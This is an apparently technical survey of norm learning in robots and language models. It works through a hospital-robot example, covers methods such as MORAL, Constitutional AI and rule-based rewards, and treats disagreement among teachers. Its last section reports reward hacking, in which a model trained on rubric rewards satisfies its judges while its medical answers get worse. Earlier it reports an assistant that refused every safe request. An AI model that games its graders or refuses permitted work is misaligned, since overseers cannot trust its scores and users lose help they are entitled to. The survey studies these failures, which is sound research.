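The robot would also have trouble explaining its actions. Scheutz and Little argue that a learner with only rewards can't represent a conflict between norms, because it has only a choice of action. If it takes grey because a bed blocks white, it can report that grey had the higher value, but not that it broke a minor norm to avoid breaking a major one.

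A designer can answer much of this objection by keeping the numbers separate until the robot has to choose. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, give each agent a reward R for its own desires and subtract a cost for norms it probably violates. Their formula amounts to

R′ = R − Σ_ν P(ν) C(ν) ν(h)

where ν(h) is 1 if the history h violates norm ν and 0 otherwise. P(ν) is the agent's current belief that the norm exists, and C(ν) is the cost of violating it. The agent can revise its belief in a norm without changing its desires, and the norm can refer to the past because ν depends on the whole history. But C(ν) is still finite, so this agent will also break a norm if it gains enough by doing so. Storing norms explicitly doesn't by itself remove the price.

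### Learning rules instead of rewards

Kasenberg and colleagues infer norms by searching for temporal-logic formulas that fit observed behaviour. They measure how badly a sequence of events violates a formula by how many steps one would have to delete before the rest satisfied it, with later steps counting less. A good formula is short and has a low score on

Viol(observed behaviour) − Viol(random behaviour)

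Suppose that porters always use the white corridor, and count each wrong trip as one violation. "Never leave the building" scores 0, because a robot choosing corridors at random would satisfy it too. "Never use red" scores −1/3, since a random robot would violate it on a third of its trips, and "Always use white" scores −2/3. The method therefore picks "Always use white". That rule doesn't specify whether red is worse than grey, so learning a rule from demonstrations doesn't remove the ambiguity that affects rewards.

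In 50 trials on a 4-by-4 grid, the researchers applied this method to an agent that followed no norm and only maximised random rewards. Following the inferred rules often earned nearly as much reward as the agent's own policy. They report no test of this method on the consent task, where they expected the search to take a long time. The experiments show that a standard reward learner failed on that norm, but they do not show that this method could learn it in practice.

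Scheutz and Little's method is much simpler. If the robot has seen only one action in a state, it treats that action as obligatory. If it has seen several, it treats them all as permitted, and everything else as forbidden unless it has evidence to the contrary. It also looks for states that all demonstrations pass through. In a simulated supermarket, shoppers who take different routes all pick up a basket and later pay, so the learner can infer that a shopper must have a basket at some point and pay after that.

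The researchers report that their agent learned the shopping task faster and without violating any norms. The agent can forbid so much because it assumes that every demonstrator follows the norms and that every action has its intended effect. In the hospital, a robot that had only seen porters use white would forbid both grey and red. If one porter then took grey, the robot would treat grey and white as equally acceptable, because the method has no grades between obligatory, permitted and forbidden.

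Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents learn a norm by noticing when others act against their own interests. Each agent starts with a probability for every possible rule. It then compares how likely others' actions would be with and without each rule, assuming everyone else knows the norms and mostly follows them. Suppose the robot gives "Never use red" a probability of 10%. Without this rule, it expects a porter to take the short red corridor on 73% of trips. After it sees one porter avoid red, the rule's probability rises to 29%, and after three such trips it reaches 86%.

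Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's rules can include triggers and deadlines. In their simulation, where agents eat apples beside a river, one possible obligation is for agents in a cleaner's role to clean the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30% polluted. Their agents needed orders of magnitude less experience than agents in earlier work that learned norms from sanctions without a model of the world. This isn't a fair test of evaluation (here, sanctions) against observation, because only Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents could plan with a model and had a ready-made language for rules.

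People can also state a norm directly. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2022) describes a system that turns sentences into *norm frames* with slots for a context, a behaviour, an evaluation and a prevalence. "You should not use the red corridor" would fill the evaluation slot with "impermissible", while "People often use the red corridor" would fill the prevalence slot with "often". A frame can therefore record that a behaviour is both common and wrong, which a single reward can't do.

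The system combines statements using *Dempster–Shafer theory*, which can leave part of its belief unassigned when the evidence is incomplete. Suppose two nurses each say that red is off limits, and each statement alone would lead the robot to assign 0.8 of its belief to "impermissible" and leave 0.2 open. Together, the statements raise the belief to 0.96 and leave 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 open. The 0.96 measures how sure the robot is that the norm exists, not how strong the norm is. The system has only three basic verdicts (obligatory, optional and impermissible), so it couldn't record that the staff merely tolerate grey. Another part of the robot would have to turn the frames into a route.

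Arnold and Scheutz argue in *Understanding the spirit of a norm* that a rigid interpretation of an explicit rule can also miss the purpose behind the norm, and that neither logic-based nor data-based approaches have dealt with that purpose. For example, a robot with the rule "Keep out of the red corridor" might stop just outside it and block the doors to the operating theatres.

### Adding context and memory to rewards

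Researchers have also tried to give reward functions some of the structure of rules. In 2020, Guo, Wang and colleagues, in *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents*, introduced CNIRL, which learns one reward function for the task and one for each norm. A neural network looks at the state s and context c and decides how much each of them counts:

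R(s, c) = Σ_k φ_k(s, c) R_k(s)

The activation scores φ_k add up to 1. If the staff tolerate deliveries through grey by day but forbid them at night, the network could increase the score of the norm against noise when the ward lights go off. The robot then wouldn't need to compromise between day and night with a single weight for grey.

Keeping the context out of the state also saves computation. With ten guests at a party, each of whom may or may not want a drink, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 contexts. According to Guo and colleagues' analysis, adding these to the state multiplies the planning work by up to the square of that number, or about a million. CNIRL multiplies it only by the number of norms. In their tests, its running time grew linearly with the number of guests, while those of three standard methods grew exponentially. CNIRL also learned when to approach a marathon runner at five supply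 points and when to keep away. They could still run only one standard method at that size, and it failed to learn this.

This saving depends on the assumption that the robot's actions don't change the context. A contrary-to-duty obligation breaks this assumption, because it takes effect when the robot violates another norm. CNIRL also has no memory unless the designer puts the relevant history into the state or context.

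A *reward machine* provides that memory by attaching rewards to the states of an automaton or to the moves between them. At the lift, it would need to remember only whether the robot last visited the pharmacy or the ward. Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*, show how to learn such a machine from comparisons. Their algorithm, REMAP, works as follows:

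1. It asks the teacher which of two sequences is better, or whether they are equally good. It might compare "pharmacy, lift, ward" with "ward, lift, ward".
2. It represents the unknown value of each sequence by a symbol and merges the symbols of sequences that the teacher considers equal.
3. It groups histories that lead to the same values whatever happens next, as far as it has checked. Each group becomes a memory state.
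4. It finds numbers that agree with all the comparisons and shows the teacher the resulting machine.
5. If the machine is wrong, the teacher gives an example that it scores incorrectly, along with the correct value, and the algorithm continues.

If the teacher is consistent and can check the whole machine, REMAP is guaranteed to find the smallest correct machine, and the number of questions grows only polynomially. A nurse could hardly check a machine against every possible sequence of trips, so another version tests the machine on a sample of sequences and, with high probability, finds one that is approximately correct. This version still needs exact values for the examples it gets wrong, and its guarantees don't cover a nurse who contradicts herself.

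REMAP largely resolves the objection about history, because the learner discovers what it needs to remember. But a reward machine still produces a single number at each step, so a large enough reward can still outweigh the penalty for breaking a norm, and the problem of mixed motives remains.

### Which methods can learn from both kinds of feedback?

The table shows what each method uses as described by its researchers. Demonstrations count as instruction, and comparisons count as evaluation.

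| Method | How it represents a norm | Instruction | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Brown group's reward model | Weights on features of the state | Yes | Yes |
| CNIRL (Guo and colleagues) | A reward function for each norm, activated by context | Yes, demonstrations | No |
| REMAP (Hsiung and colleagues) | Rewards with memory | No | Yes, comparisons and corrected values |
| Normative restraining bolts (Neufeld and colleagues) | Formulas and penalties written by a designer | No | No |
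| Norm inference (Kasenberg and colleagues) | Temporal-logic formulas | Yes, demonstrations | No |
| Constraint extraction (Scheutz and Little) | Obligatory and permitted actions | Yes, demonstrations | No |
| Bayesian rule induction (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan) | Rules with triggers and deadlines | Only by watching others act | No |
| Norm frames (Olson and Forbus) | Slots filled from sentences | Yes, in words | No |

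Some of these gaps look easy to fill. CNIRL learns from demonstrations by following the gradient of log π(a | s, c), which the Brown robot also follows to learn from instructions. Multiplying that gradient by a rating f would let CNIRL learn from evaluations too, although repeated criticism could lower its weights without limit.

Bayesian rule induction could use evaluations without this problem. It would need only an estimate of how likely criticism is with and without each rule. Suppose the robot again gives "Never use red" a probability of 10%, and expects a nurse to criticise a trip through red 90% of the time if the rule exists and 10% of the time if it doesn't. One criticism raises the probability to 50% and a second raises it to 90%. Further criticism would make the robot more certain of the rule but would not increase the penalty for breaking it. The robot would have to consider how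 strongly the nurse objects, as well as how often, to learn how serious a violation is.

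## Whose norms does the learner acquire when teachers err or disagree?

When a nurse criticises a robot's trip through a red corridor, she may be expressing a norm of the whole hospital or just her own dislike of red floors. Suppose the weight she gives a corridor is n + t, where n is what the staff as a whole demand and t is her own taste. All her feedback depends on the sum, so a reward model can learn from it that red is worth −4 to her, but however much she gives, it can't learn whether n is −4 or 0. Feedback from other teachers can help separate the two. If ten nurses all put red near −4 but put grey anywhere from −3 to +1, taste probably explains the spread in grey but not the agreement about red.

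People demand that others follow norms, so agreement alone doesn't prove that a norm exists. Everybody at the beach may like ice cream without demanding that others like it. The robot could therefore learn more from seeing a nurse rebuke a porter in the red corridor than from another rating of its own trip.

Current language models make poor use of such evidence. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) put a newcomer model into a discussion of exam questions with two established models. The established models followed a hidden norm, such as replacing "because" with a made-up word, and refused to share their reasoning if the newcomer broke it. In one test, they also had quirks they didn't enforce. The newcomers copied the quirks along with the norm, and those that followed the norm better also copied more of the quirks. Directing a newcomer's attention to the refusals reduced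 the copying but didn't stop it, and neither did penalising unnecessary imitation. A robot with this weakness might conclude from watching porters that it must use the white corridor and whistle on the way.

In *NormGym*, a red cross marks any agent that breaks the hidden norm, so a newcomer can learn from the crosses other agents receive as well as its own. It has 200 steps to learn, then must complete new two-part tasks without further learning. The best language model completed both parts without a violation in 55.3% of test episodes. Models sometimes changed their behaviour after being sanctioned, but they struggled to learn from seeing other agents sanctioned.

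### When half the staff forbid an action

Suppose a bed blocks the white corridor, and half of the nurses forbid the robot to use the grey one while the other half allow it. If a prohibition counts as −1 and a permission as 0, a learner that predicts ratings, as TAMER does, settles on −0.5, a moderate prohibition that none of the nurses holds. It would settle on the same number in a ward where every nurse mildly objects to grey, although an occasional trip through grey would slightly annoy everyone in that ward and anger half of the nurses in this one.

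The Brown robot's evaluation formula uses the rating as a multiplier, so it doesn't settle on a compromise when nurses disagree. If a permission counts as 0, the nurses who allow grey have no effect, and the others' complaints push its weight down as far as complaints from every nurse would, but half as fast. If the nurses who allow grey say "Good" instead, their +1s cancel the −1s on average, and the robot treats grey like a corridor nobody has mentioned. The same split can produce a ban or no norm at all, depending on how the designer records a permission.

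Comparisons have a different problem, which is that pooling them can favour an option that is worse on average. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes the standard approach, in which each person has their own utilities but the designer fits one reward function to everyone's pooled choices. Suppose six of ten nurses value a trip through grey 2 points above waiting for someone to move the bed, and the other four value it 4 points below. The average is −0.4, so waiting is better. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the first group chooses grey in 88% of comparisons and the second in 2%. Grey therefore wins about 54% of the pooled comparisons, and the fitted reward puts it 0.14 above waiting. A nurse who objects strongly can only choose waiting every time, so pooling loses much of the strength of her objection.

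*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorted the disagreements in datasets used to train language models and traced most of them to causes other than noise, such as vague tasks and differing tastes in style. Designers often treat such disagreement as noise, and the paper found that standard reward models failed to account for the differences.

Some newer reward models predict a range of opinions instead of a single number:

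- *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains models to predict a mean and a standard deviation. For grey, this would separate the divided ward (a standard deviation of 0.5) from the ward where everyone mildly objects (near 0). But a bell curve centred on −0.5 still makes −0.5 the most likely opinion.
- *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) predicts a probability for each score, so the model can put one peak at −1 and another at 0.
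- *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that people's ratings often form clusters or opposing camps. Its model's predictions had several peaks more often where people disagreed more, which suggests that a reward model can learn to recognise a contested case.

The robot still has to decide where to go. One option is to learn nothing from contested cases. *Judging the Judges* (2026) measures the disagreement between two judges as

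d = (highest score − lowest score) / (number of grades − 1)

so scores of 2 and 5 on a five-point scale give 0.75. If d exceeds a threshold, the method replaces the answer's reward with the average for the uncontested answers in its group, and the answer has no effect on training. The learner then avoids training on a number that neither judge meant. But in the hospital, it would learn nothing about grey, the corridor about which the staff feel most strongly.

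Letting the learner choose whom to follow can introduce bias. In *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning* (2025), agents with several conflicting advisers overwhelmingly chose conservative, low-reward advisers over others that offered much higher rewards. A robot that selected its teachers this way could adopt one group's view of grey cases even though nobody in the hospital chose that group.

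### A separate reward function for each teacher

Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, keep the teachers apart until the learner has to act. Their method, developed at Delft University of Technology, is short for multi-objective reinforced active learning. It works as follows:

1. It learns one reward function from each expert's demonstrations. A policy tries to imitate the expert while a classifier tries to tell the two apart, and the reward function comes from the classifier.
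2. It divides each reward function by the size of the total that its own imitation policy earns, so that no expert dominates because of scale.
3. It gives each reward function r_i a weight w_i of 0 or more. At first, all allowed combinations of weights are equally likely. The agent trains on the weighted sum, using the average of each weight.
4. It shows one person two of the agent's recent paths and asks which is better. It looks for a pair for which either answer would rule out many combinations of weights.
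5. It updates the probabilities of the weights and goes back to training the agent.

The update uses the Bradley–Terry formula. The reward for path ξ is the weighted sum w · r(ξ), where r(ξ) lists the reward each expert's function gives that path.

The demonstrations supply the candidate norms, and the evaluations, which are comparisons between paths, set the priorities among them. The method can work with few questions because the person comparing paths doesn't have to teach any norm from scratch.

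Suppose the robot has learned one reward function from the day staff and another from the night staff. Both functions give red −4 and a long detour through another building −1, but the day staff's function gives grey +1 and the night staff's gives it −3. If the two functions' weights add up to 1 and start out equal on average, grey is worth −1, the same as the detour. The head nurse then compares a trip through grey with a trip by the detour and prefers the detour. Her answer raises the night staff's average weight from 0.50 to 0.64 and lowers grey to about −1.6. If she gives the same answer again, the weight rises to 0.73 and grey falls to about −1.9. Red stays at −4 because the two groups agree about it.

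Peschl and colleagues tested the method on two simulated grids. In the first, Emergency, an agent had 75 steps to escort six lost people and to use a fire extinguisher in one corner. The designers supplied the reward for fighting the fire, and the agent learned the norm of helping people from 50 demonstrations. A program then answered the agent's questions by preferring whichever path saved more people, and it broke ties by time at the extinguisher.

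After 10 questions, the agent consistently saved everyone but somewhat neglected the fire. After 25, it handled both the rescue and the fire well. The table compares this method with an earlier one that learns a single reward model from comparisons alone.

| | MORAL | Single reward model |
|---|---|---|
| People saved, out of 6 | 5.76 | 5.62 |
| Steps spent at the extinguisher | 40.1 | 12.3 |
| Comparisons used | 25 | 1,000 |

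The difference in the number of comparisons overstates the advantage, because the single model had neither the demonstrations nor the ready-made reward for fighting the fire. Still, the result shows that a learner can learn a lot from a few comparisons once it has candidate norms to choose from.

In the second grid, Delivery, the goals did conflict, because 50 steps were too few for the agent to deliver all the packages, help all the people and clean all the dirty tiles. One demonstrator helped people and the other cleaned tiles, and both avoided stepping on vases. The researchers tested the method with many target ratios, such as three deliveries for each person helped and each tile cleaned. With 25 questions per run, the agent's behaviour came close to most of the targets.

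The agent learned to avoid the vases without separate feedback about them when the demonstrators' rewards had enough weight. It broke more vases as the weight on deliveries grew, because the delivery reward did not depend on whether vases broke. The agent can therefore still trade a norm against task reward, even when all the teachers share that norm.

In a further test, the researchers removed the delivery reward and had a hostile program always prefer the path that broke more vases. The agent still broke fewer vases as training went on, because both reward functions penalised breakage and no combination of positive weights can turn two penalties into a reward. For the same reason, changing the weights couldn't correct a mistake that both demonstrators had made. If all the porters cut through a room they should leave alone, the head nurse's comparisons couldn't teach the robot to avoid it,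 because neither reward function would contain that norm.

The method was also sensitive to careless answers. When each answer had a 10% chance of being random, the agent's behaviour moved sharply away from the target ratio, though further increases in noise had a smaller effect. Choosing the questions well partly made up for this, and with 30% random answers it still worked slightly better than selecting questions at random and getting perfect answers.

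All of these teachers were programs, and the method requires each demonstration to be labelled with the expert it came from. Peschl and colleagues also concede that learning a separate reward function for everyone may be impractical with large amounts of real data. A more basic limit is that one person answers all the comparisons. The day and night staff each get a reward function, but the head nurse decides how much each counts, so the disagreement becomes one about who should make that decision. Letting several people answer would bring back the problem of pooling, but only for the weights, not for the norms everyone agrees on.

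### Treating all feedback as fallible

Teachers may also differ because one of them is wrong. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), suggests multiplying each person's contribution to the training loss by a reliability score. The score measures whether people give consistent answers, for example at different times or when the wording changes. This would reduce the influence of a nurse who answers at random, but not of one who has always hated red floors, since her answers are consistent.

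A learner can instead infer a teacher's reliability from what other people say. Suppose a new nurse is equally likely to be careful (right 90% of the time) or careless (right half the time). She says that grey is forbidden and that the east lift is forbidden. If the robot had no view on either, it now gives each claim a 70% probability of being true. A senior nurse, whom the robot assumes to be right 90% of the time, then says that grey is allowed. The probability that grey is forbidden falls to 21%, and the probability that the new nurse is careful falls from 50% to 26%. The probability that the east lift is forbidden also falls, to 61%, although nobody has contradicted that claim.

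This robot has changed how it interprets an old comment, but it can't question its assumption about the senior nurse. Abram Demski, in *Learning Normativity*, argues that a learner of norms should be able to question any such assumption. Demonstrations can be imperfect, instructions can be wrong, and approval is useful evidence but not a standard of correctness. His main example is language. Children learn to tell correct usage from incorrect even though they hear plenty of mistakes and nobody can state all the rules of English.

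The difficulty is that advice on how to read feedback is also feedback. If the head nurse tells the robot to ignore complaints made at the end of a long shift, she may be mistaken too, and so may anyone who comments on her advice. *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, a later essay by Demski, sets out what a system would need in order to recover from errors at any of these levels:

- It should accept feedback that the teacher marks as uncertain, and be able to reinterpret old feedback later.
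- It should share lessons between levels, because people can't comment on very many of them. If tired people exaggerate, that affects their ratings of the robot and also their opinions of other teachers.
- It should accept criticism of its reasoning as well as its actions, and apply that criticism to similar reasoning elsewhere. Suppose the robot uses grey only when the nurse who complains about it is off duty. Each trip might look acceptable on its own, so she would need to object to the way it plans.

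Demski tried to meet these requirements with *quantilizers*. A quantilizer takes options from a source that is probably safe, ranks them by an estimate of their value, and picks at random from the top few per cent because the estimate may be wrong. In his recursive version, the same procedure also selects the estimate, the source and the percentage, until further rounds make no difference. He says the proposal doesn't achieve reinterpretable feedback and may not be open to criticism of its whole reasoning process.

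Jérémy, Adam Shimi and Joe Collman reviewed the agenda in 2021 and questioned whether language has a single correct usage for a learner to approach, since journalistic standards differ in how they treat facts, and the norms of fiction vary by genre and reader. The objection also applies to the hospital if the day and night staff have different norms. A robot that treated the difference as error would look for one correct rule about grey when there are two.

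The reviewers also doubt that the series of levels can end satisfactorily. A general principle such as preferring simple explanations could apply at every level, but the system would still need feedback on how to apply it. If the system evaluates its own learning, the outcome depends heavily on its starting point, and different systems might reach different conclusions about the same norms. The reviewers accept that a research agenda can leave such problems open. Nobody has shown that a robot needs all these levels, and one that can change how much weight it gives each nurse may be good enough for choosing a corridor.

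### Inferring norms instead of values

According to Demski, norms come out of complex negotiation between people, so they needn't result from maximising any set of values. A learner that infers an existing norm can therefore use a settlement the community has already reached instead of having to add up everybody's preferences itself.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher whose work Jérémy compares with Demski's, recommends this approach for AI systems in general. He expects ordinary research to keep improving what systems can do, and thinks catastrophes would come from systems that don't know what *not* to do, which they could mostly learn from norms. People could then keep making the larger decisions and use AI systems as tools, without first defining human values completely. He also thinks norms are easier to learn than values, because people learn their society's norms but don't fully know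 their own values. Researchers can already test systems on familiar norms, but they have no agreed account of values to test against.

This plan has several weaknesses. Norms differ between groups and change over time, so the learner has to know whose norms apply and keep them up to date. A capable system might also follow every norm but use a workaround nobody foresaw, as when a robot barred from the red corridor sends the medication down a laundry chute. Shah considers such workarounds very likely if the norms are fixed, but thinks the approach may work if the norms change as fast as the world does. Norms about what to avoid also don't specify the robot's task, so it still needs prescriptions or a reward for deliveries.

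Inferring norms also helps only where a norm exists. If half of the nurses forbid grey and the other half allow it, they may have no shared norm for the robot to infer. The robot should then record the disagreement and ask the staff to decide, because even if it understood every nurse's feedback perfectly, it wouldn't know what they would agree on.

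## How do language models combine written norms with ratings?

Suppose the hospital also runs a chat assistant, and a visitor asks it which room another patient is in. The staff could write a rule for such requests, such as "Decline, apologise briefly and suggest the front desk". They could also read the assistant's answer and rate it 2 out of 7. Developers of language models use both methods. They write *principles*, or *rubrics* that list the criteria for a good answer, to instruct the model how to act, and they use ratings or comparisons to evaluate its answers.

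A principle is closer to a general rule, or to a description such as "Red corridors are for surgical staff only", than to an instruction. It covers many prompts and leaves the model to work out what each one requires. For a language model, the closest counterpart of an instruction such as "Take the white corridor" is an ideal answer that somebody writes for one prompt.

A rule may also be irrelevant to a prompt. In *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025), a language model checks answers against written rules, and it might have to apply a rule about animal protection to a prompt about cybercrime. The method scores an answer by the probability that the model replies "Yes, it follows the rule" minus the probability that it replies "No". When a rule is irrelevant, both probabilities tend to be low, so the score stays near 0.

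The robot in the corridor receives the nurse's instruction directly. In most of the methods below, a second model uses a written principle to evaluate the answers of the model being trained, which receives the norm through these evaluations and may never be shown the principle.

### From principles to comparisons

Researchers at Anthropic introduced an early version of this approach. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. They wrote 16 principles and started from a model that people had trained only to be helpful. The method works as follows:

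1. The helpful model answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful reply, such as a request for help with getting into a neighbour's wifi.
2. It criticises its own answer according to a principle drawn at random, then rewrites the answer. It repeats this step until it has four revisions.
3. The researchers train a second model on the revisions, along with ordinary helpful answers.
4. The second model writes two answers to each prompt. A *feedback model* reads them with a randomly drawn principle and estimates the probability that each is the better one.
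5. A *preference model*, which is a reward model trained on comparisons, learns from these labels and from human comparisons of helpfulness.
6. Reinforcement learning trains the second model to write answers that the preference model scores highly.

One principle is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". Steps 2 and 3 turn such principles into ideal answers for particular prompts, which resemble instructions, and steps 4 and 5 turn the principles into evaluations. A single reward model learned from 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness and 182,831 comparisons of harmlessness made by the feedback model.

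Using probabilities as labels limits how far a single comparison can push the scores apart. If the preference model follows the Bradley–Terry formula, it fits a label of 70% exactly when one answer scores ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, higher than the other. A label of 100% would keep pushing the scores apart without limit, much as repeated criticism did with the red corridor. When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities came out close to 0% or 100%, and the trained assistants gave more extreme answers. Bai and colleagues restricted these labels to between 40% and 60%, which limits the gap to about 0.41 by the same formula, and the assistants behaved better.

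Crowdworkers judged the assistants trained with written principles more harmless than those trained on human labels for harm, and not much less helpful. However, the test favoured the principles. The crowdworkers were told to prefer an answer that explains its objection over an equally harmless but evasive one, while the human labels came from an earlier period when labellers had often rewarded evasiveness. The assistants trained on those labels had therefore learned an outdated norm. The developers could change a principle by editing a sentence, but changing the human labels would have required collecting new ones. The result is therefore stronger evidence that written principles are easy to update than that they teach better than ratings.

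Even with the principles, assistants that trained for too long became harsh towards users, or told most people who sent a provocative prompt that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Rewording the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help. Adding more principles didn't significantly affect how harmless the revised answers were, but it made them more varied. A later paper, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), trained some preference models on comparisons about specific traits and others on comparisons that applied a general principle about what is good for humanity.

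### Adding graded rules to a learned reward

A principle such as "choose the less harmful response" leaves the definition of "harmful" to the feedback model. Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI replaced such principles with much narrower statements in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024). Their policy sorts requests into types and assigns each type a response: a brief refusal for criminal advice, a gentler refusal for someone who wants to harm themselves, or a full answer for a safe request. Like a norm, each entry specifies a context and an action.

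A grader model reads each answer and estimates the probability that certain *propositions* are true of it. There are 21 in all, such as "contains a short apology" and "contains judgmental language". Rules group the propositions into five classes of answer, from ideal down to one with disallowed content. The total reward for an answer c to a prompt p is

R_tot(p, c) = R_rm(p, c) + Σ_i w_i φ_i(p, c)

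where R_rm is a reward model trained on human comparisons of helpfulness. The features φ_i are the probabilities of the propositions and classes, and the w_i are their weights. To find the weights, the researchers generated answers of known quality for each prompt and minimised the average of

max(0, 1 + R_tot(worse answer) − R_tot(better answer))

over all pairs. This *hinge loss* is 0 once the better answer leads by at least 1.

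For example, suppose R_rm gives 2.0 to an answer that reveals the patient's room and 0.5 to a polite refusal. The rules then have to favour the refusal by 2.5 for it to lead by 1 overall. If the only feature is "reveals a patient's room", and the grader gives it a probability of 0.95 for the first answer and 0.05 for the second, a weight of −2.5/0.9, or about −2.8, is enough. If the grader were less certain and gave 0.6 and 0.4, the weight would have to be −12.5.

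Unlike the Brown group's formula for criticism, the hinge loss stops lowering the weight once the lead is large enough. But a large enough difference in R_rm can still outweigh the rule, as with any finite penalty.

Mu and colleagues compared this method with human ratings of the same norms. Annotators who knew the policies well rated four answers to each prompt from 1 to 7, and a reward model was trained on these ratings together with the helpfulness data. The first assistant trained with this reward model refused every safe request in the evaluation. Only a third of the data for safe requests included a bad refusal, so the reward model was trained on too few low-rated refusals. The researchers added more bad refusals before the comparison below, in which members of their team judged the answers without knowing which model had produced them.

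| Safety feedback for the large model | Answers without unsafe content | Safe requests answered | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Written rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The *F1 score* is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, so it is high only if both are high. The assistant trained with rules answered many more safe requests than the one trained with ratings, but also gave slightly more unsafe answers. The rule-trained assistant's lead over an assistant with no safety feedback is within the margin of error here, but was clearer on a set of unsafe prompts from real conversations. Llama Guard, an independent safety classifier, labelled as safe 85.7% of answers from the assistant with no safety feedback, 95.2% from the one trained with rules and 98.8% from the one trained with ratings.

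The researchers also trained medium-sized models with different combinations of feedback, which comes closer to separating the effects of rules from those of ratings. An automated grader scored these models.

| Reward on safety prompts | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons (no training on safety prompts) | 89.9 |
| Helpfulness comparisons and human safety ratings | 85.7 |
| Rules alone | 92.7 |
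| Helpfulness comparisons and rules | 94.1 |
| Helpfulness comparisons, human safety ratings and rules | 93.9 |

Adding rules to the reward model with human safety ratings raised the score by 8.2 points, mostly because the assistant refused fewer safe requests. But a few hours of writing rules won't necessarily replace ratings. The scores for rules alone and for rules with helpfulness comparisons differ by only 1.4 points, and each has a standard error of nearly 1. The "rules alone" model also still used the learned reward on ordinary prompts. The automated grader checked the same propositions that the rules had rewarded, which may have favoured the models trained on them.

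In this combination, the two kinds of feedback mostly cover different norms, with rules for refusals and comparisons for helpfulness. The nurse's instruction and criticism, by contrast, both concern the corridors. The method also depends on a capable grader. On the researchers' test set, the largest grader judged 93.6% of propositions correctly and the smallest 43.8%, worse than guessing.

### Reward models that read the principle

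OpenAI's graders needed a carefully tuned prompt for each proposition. A more flexible reward model would accept any principle as input. *RewardAnything* (2025) defines the task as learning a function S(P, Q, X) that scores how well an answer X to a prompt Q follows a principle P, even when P was absent from training. The hospital could then change its policy by giving the reward model a new sentence, without changing any weights.

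At NVIDIA, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, trained such a model on comments that people had written about answers. A comment such as "It would be better with inline comments in the code" contains a criterion and a verdict, so a language model can convert it into the principle "includes inline comments" and the answer "no". The researchers had the language model quote the part of the comment that supported each principle, and discarded principles without a credible quotation. They then trained a reward model to reply "yes" or "no" when given a prompt, an answer and a principle. The reward is

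log P(yes) − log P(no)

so an answer that satisfies the principle with a probability of 90% earns ln 9, or about 2.2.

This method adds a reason to each rating. From the label "Delivers on time: yes", the robot would have learned that the nurse said "Good job" because it arrived on time, not because of the red corridor. But the number measures the model's confidence that an answer meets the principle, not the principle's importance.

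The filtering also removed cases where norms are graded or disputed. Wang and colleagues dropped principles that an answer met only "partially" (13.8% of the total), because people mean different things by words such as "slightly". They also kept a principle only if all the other annotators of the same answer had mentioned something similar. This reduced 1.2 million principles to about 100,000. If the staff had called a trip through grey partly acceptable, or had disagreed about it, grey would have dropped out of the training data.

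The researchers compared the model with a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on comparisons of the same answers. RM-Bench and JudgeBench measure how often a reward model picks the better of two answers.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| Reads a principle, always "accuracy of information" | 81.9 | 70.9 |
| Reads a principle chosen for each category of question | 83.6 | 76.3 |

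The last model did best, but the researchers helped it by choosing a suitable principle for each category. When it had to use the same principle throughout, its lead over the comparison model on JudgeBench fell from 7.4 points to 2.0. The results support giving a model principles when someone knows which one applies. A hospital assistant would have to find the relevant rule itself before its reward model could use it.

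Wang and colleagues then used their reward model to train an assistant, Qwen3-32B. This raised the assistant's score on Arena Hard v2, a test that compares answers to difficult requests, from 44.0 to 55.6. Training with the comparison model raised it to 47.5. The gap can't be due to the principles alone, because their reward model also reasoned step by step before each verdict and the comparison model didn't.

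Comparisons can also help correct written rules. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) keeps a bank of written criteria and learns from people's preferences how much weight to give each one. Its loss, like OpenAI's, encourages a margin between the better and worse answers. It then refines the criteria using pairs that are hard to separate. *C2* (2026) addresses bad criteria. Its reward model receives +1 for choosing the answer people preferred and −1 for choosing the other. It also receives +1 for correctly judging whether the rubric it was given was helpful or misleading, and −1 for judging incorrectly. This training encourages the model to disregard rules that would lead it to the wrong verdict.

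### When a model learns to satisfy the rubric

Many developers now use rubrics directly as rewards. A language model checks an answer against each criterion, and the model being trained receives a higher reward for each one the answer meets. This can lead to reward hacking. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a model trained on medical questions covered more of the training rubric but did worse on criteria set by physicians. The size of both changes depended on which language model judged the answers.

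| Judge | Change in rubric coverage | Change on physicians' criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao-lite, from the same family as the training judge | +17.7 points | −8.2 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +5.5 points | −28.1 points |

Doubao-lite, the judge related to the one used in training, measured a larger improvement and a smaller decline than DeepSeek-V4-Pro did. It also became more lenient relative to DeepSeek-V4-Pro during training. Doubao-lite accepted the answer and DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected it on 27.5% of the physicians' criteria before training and on about 45% after. The model had apparently learned to write answers that one family of judges accepts, which isn't the same as learning the norm.

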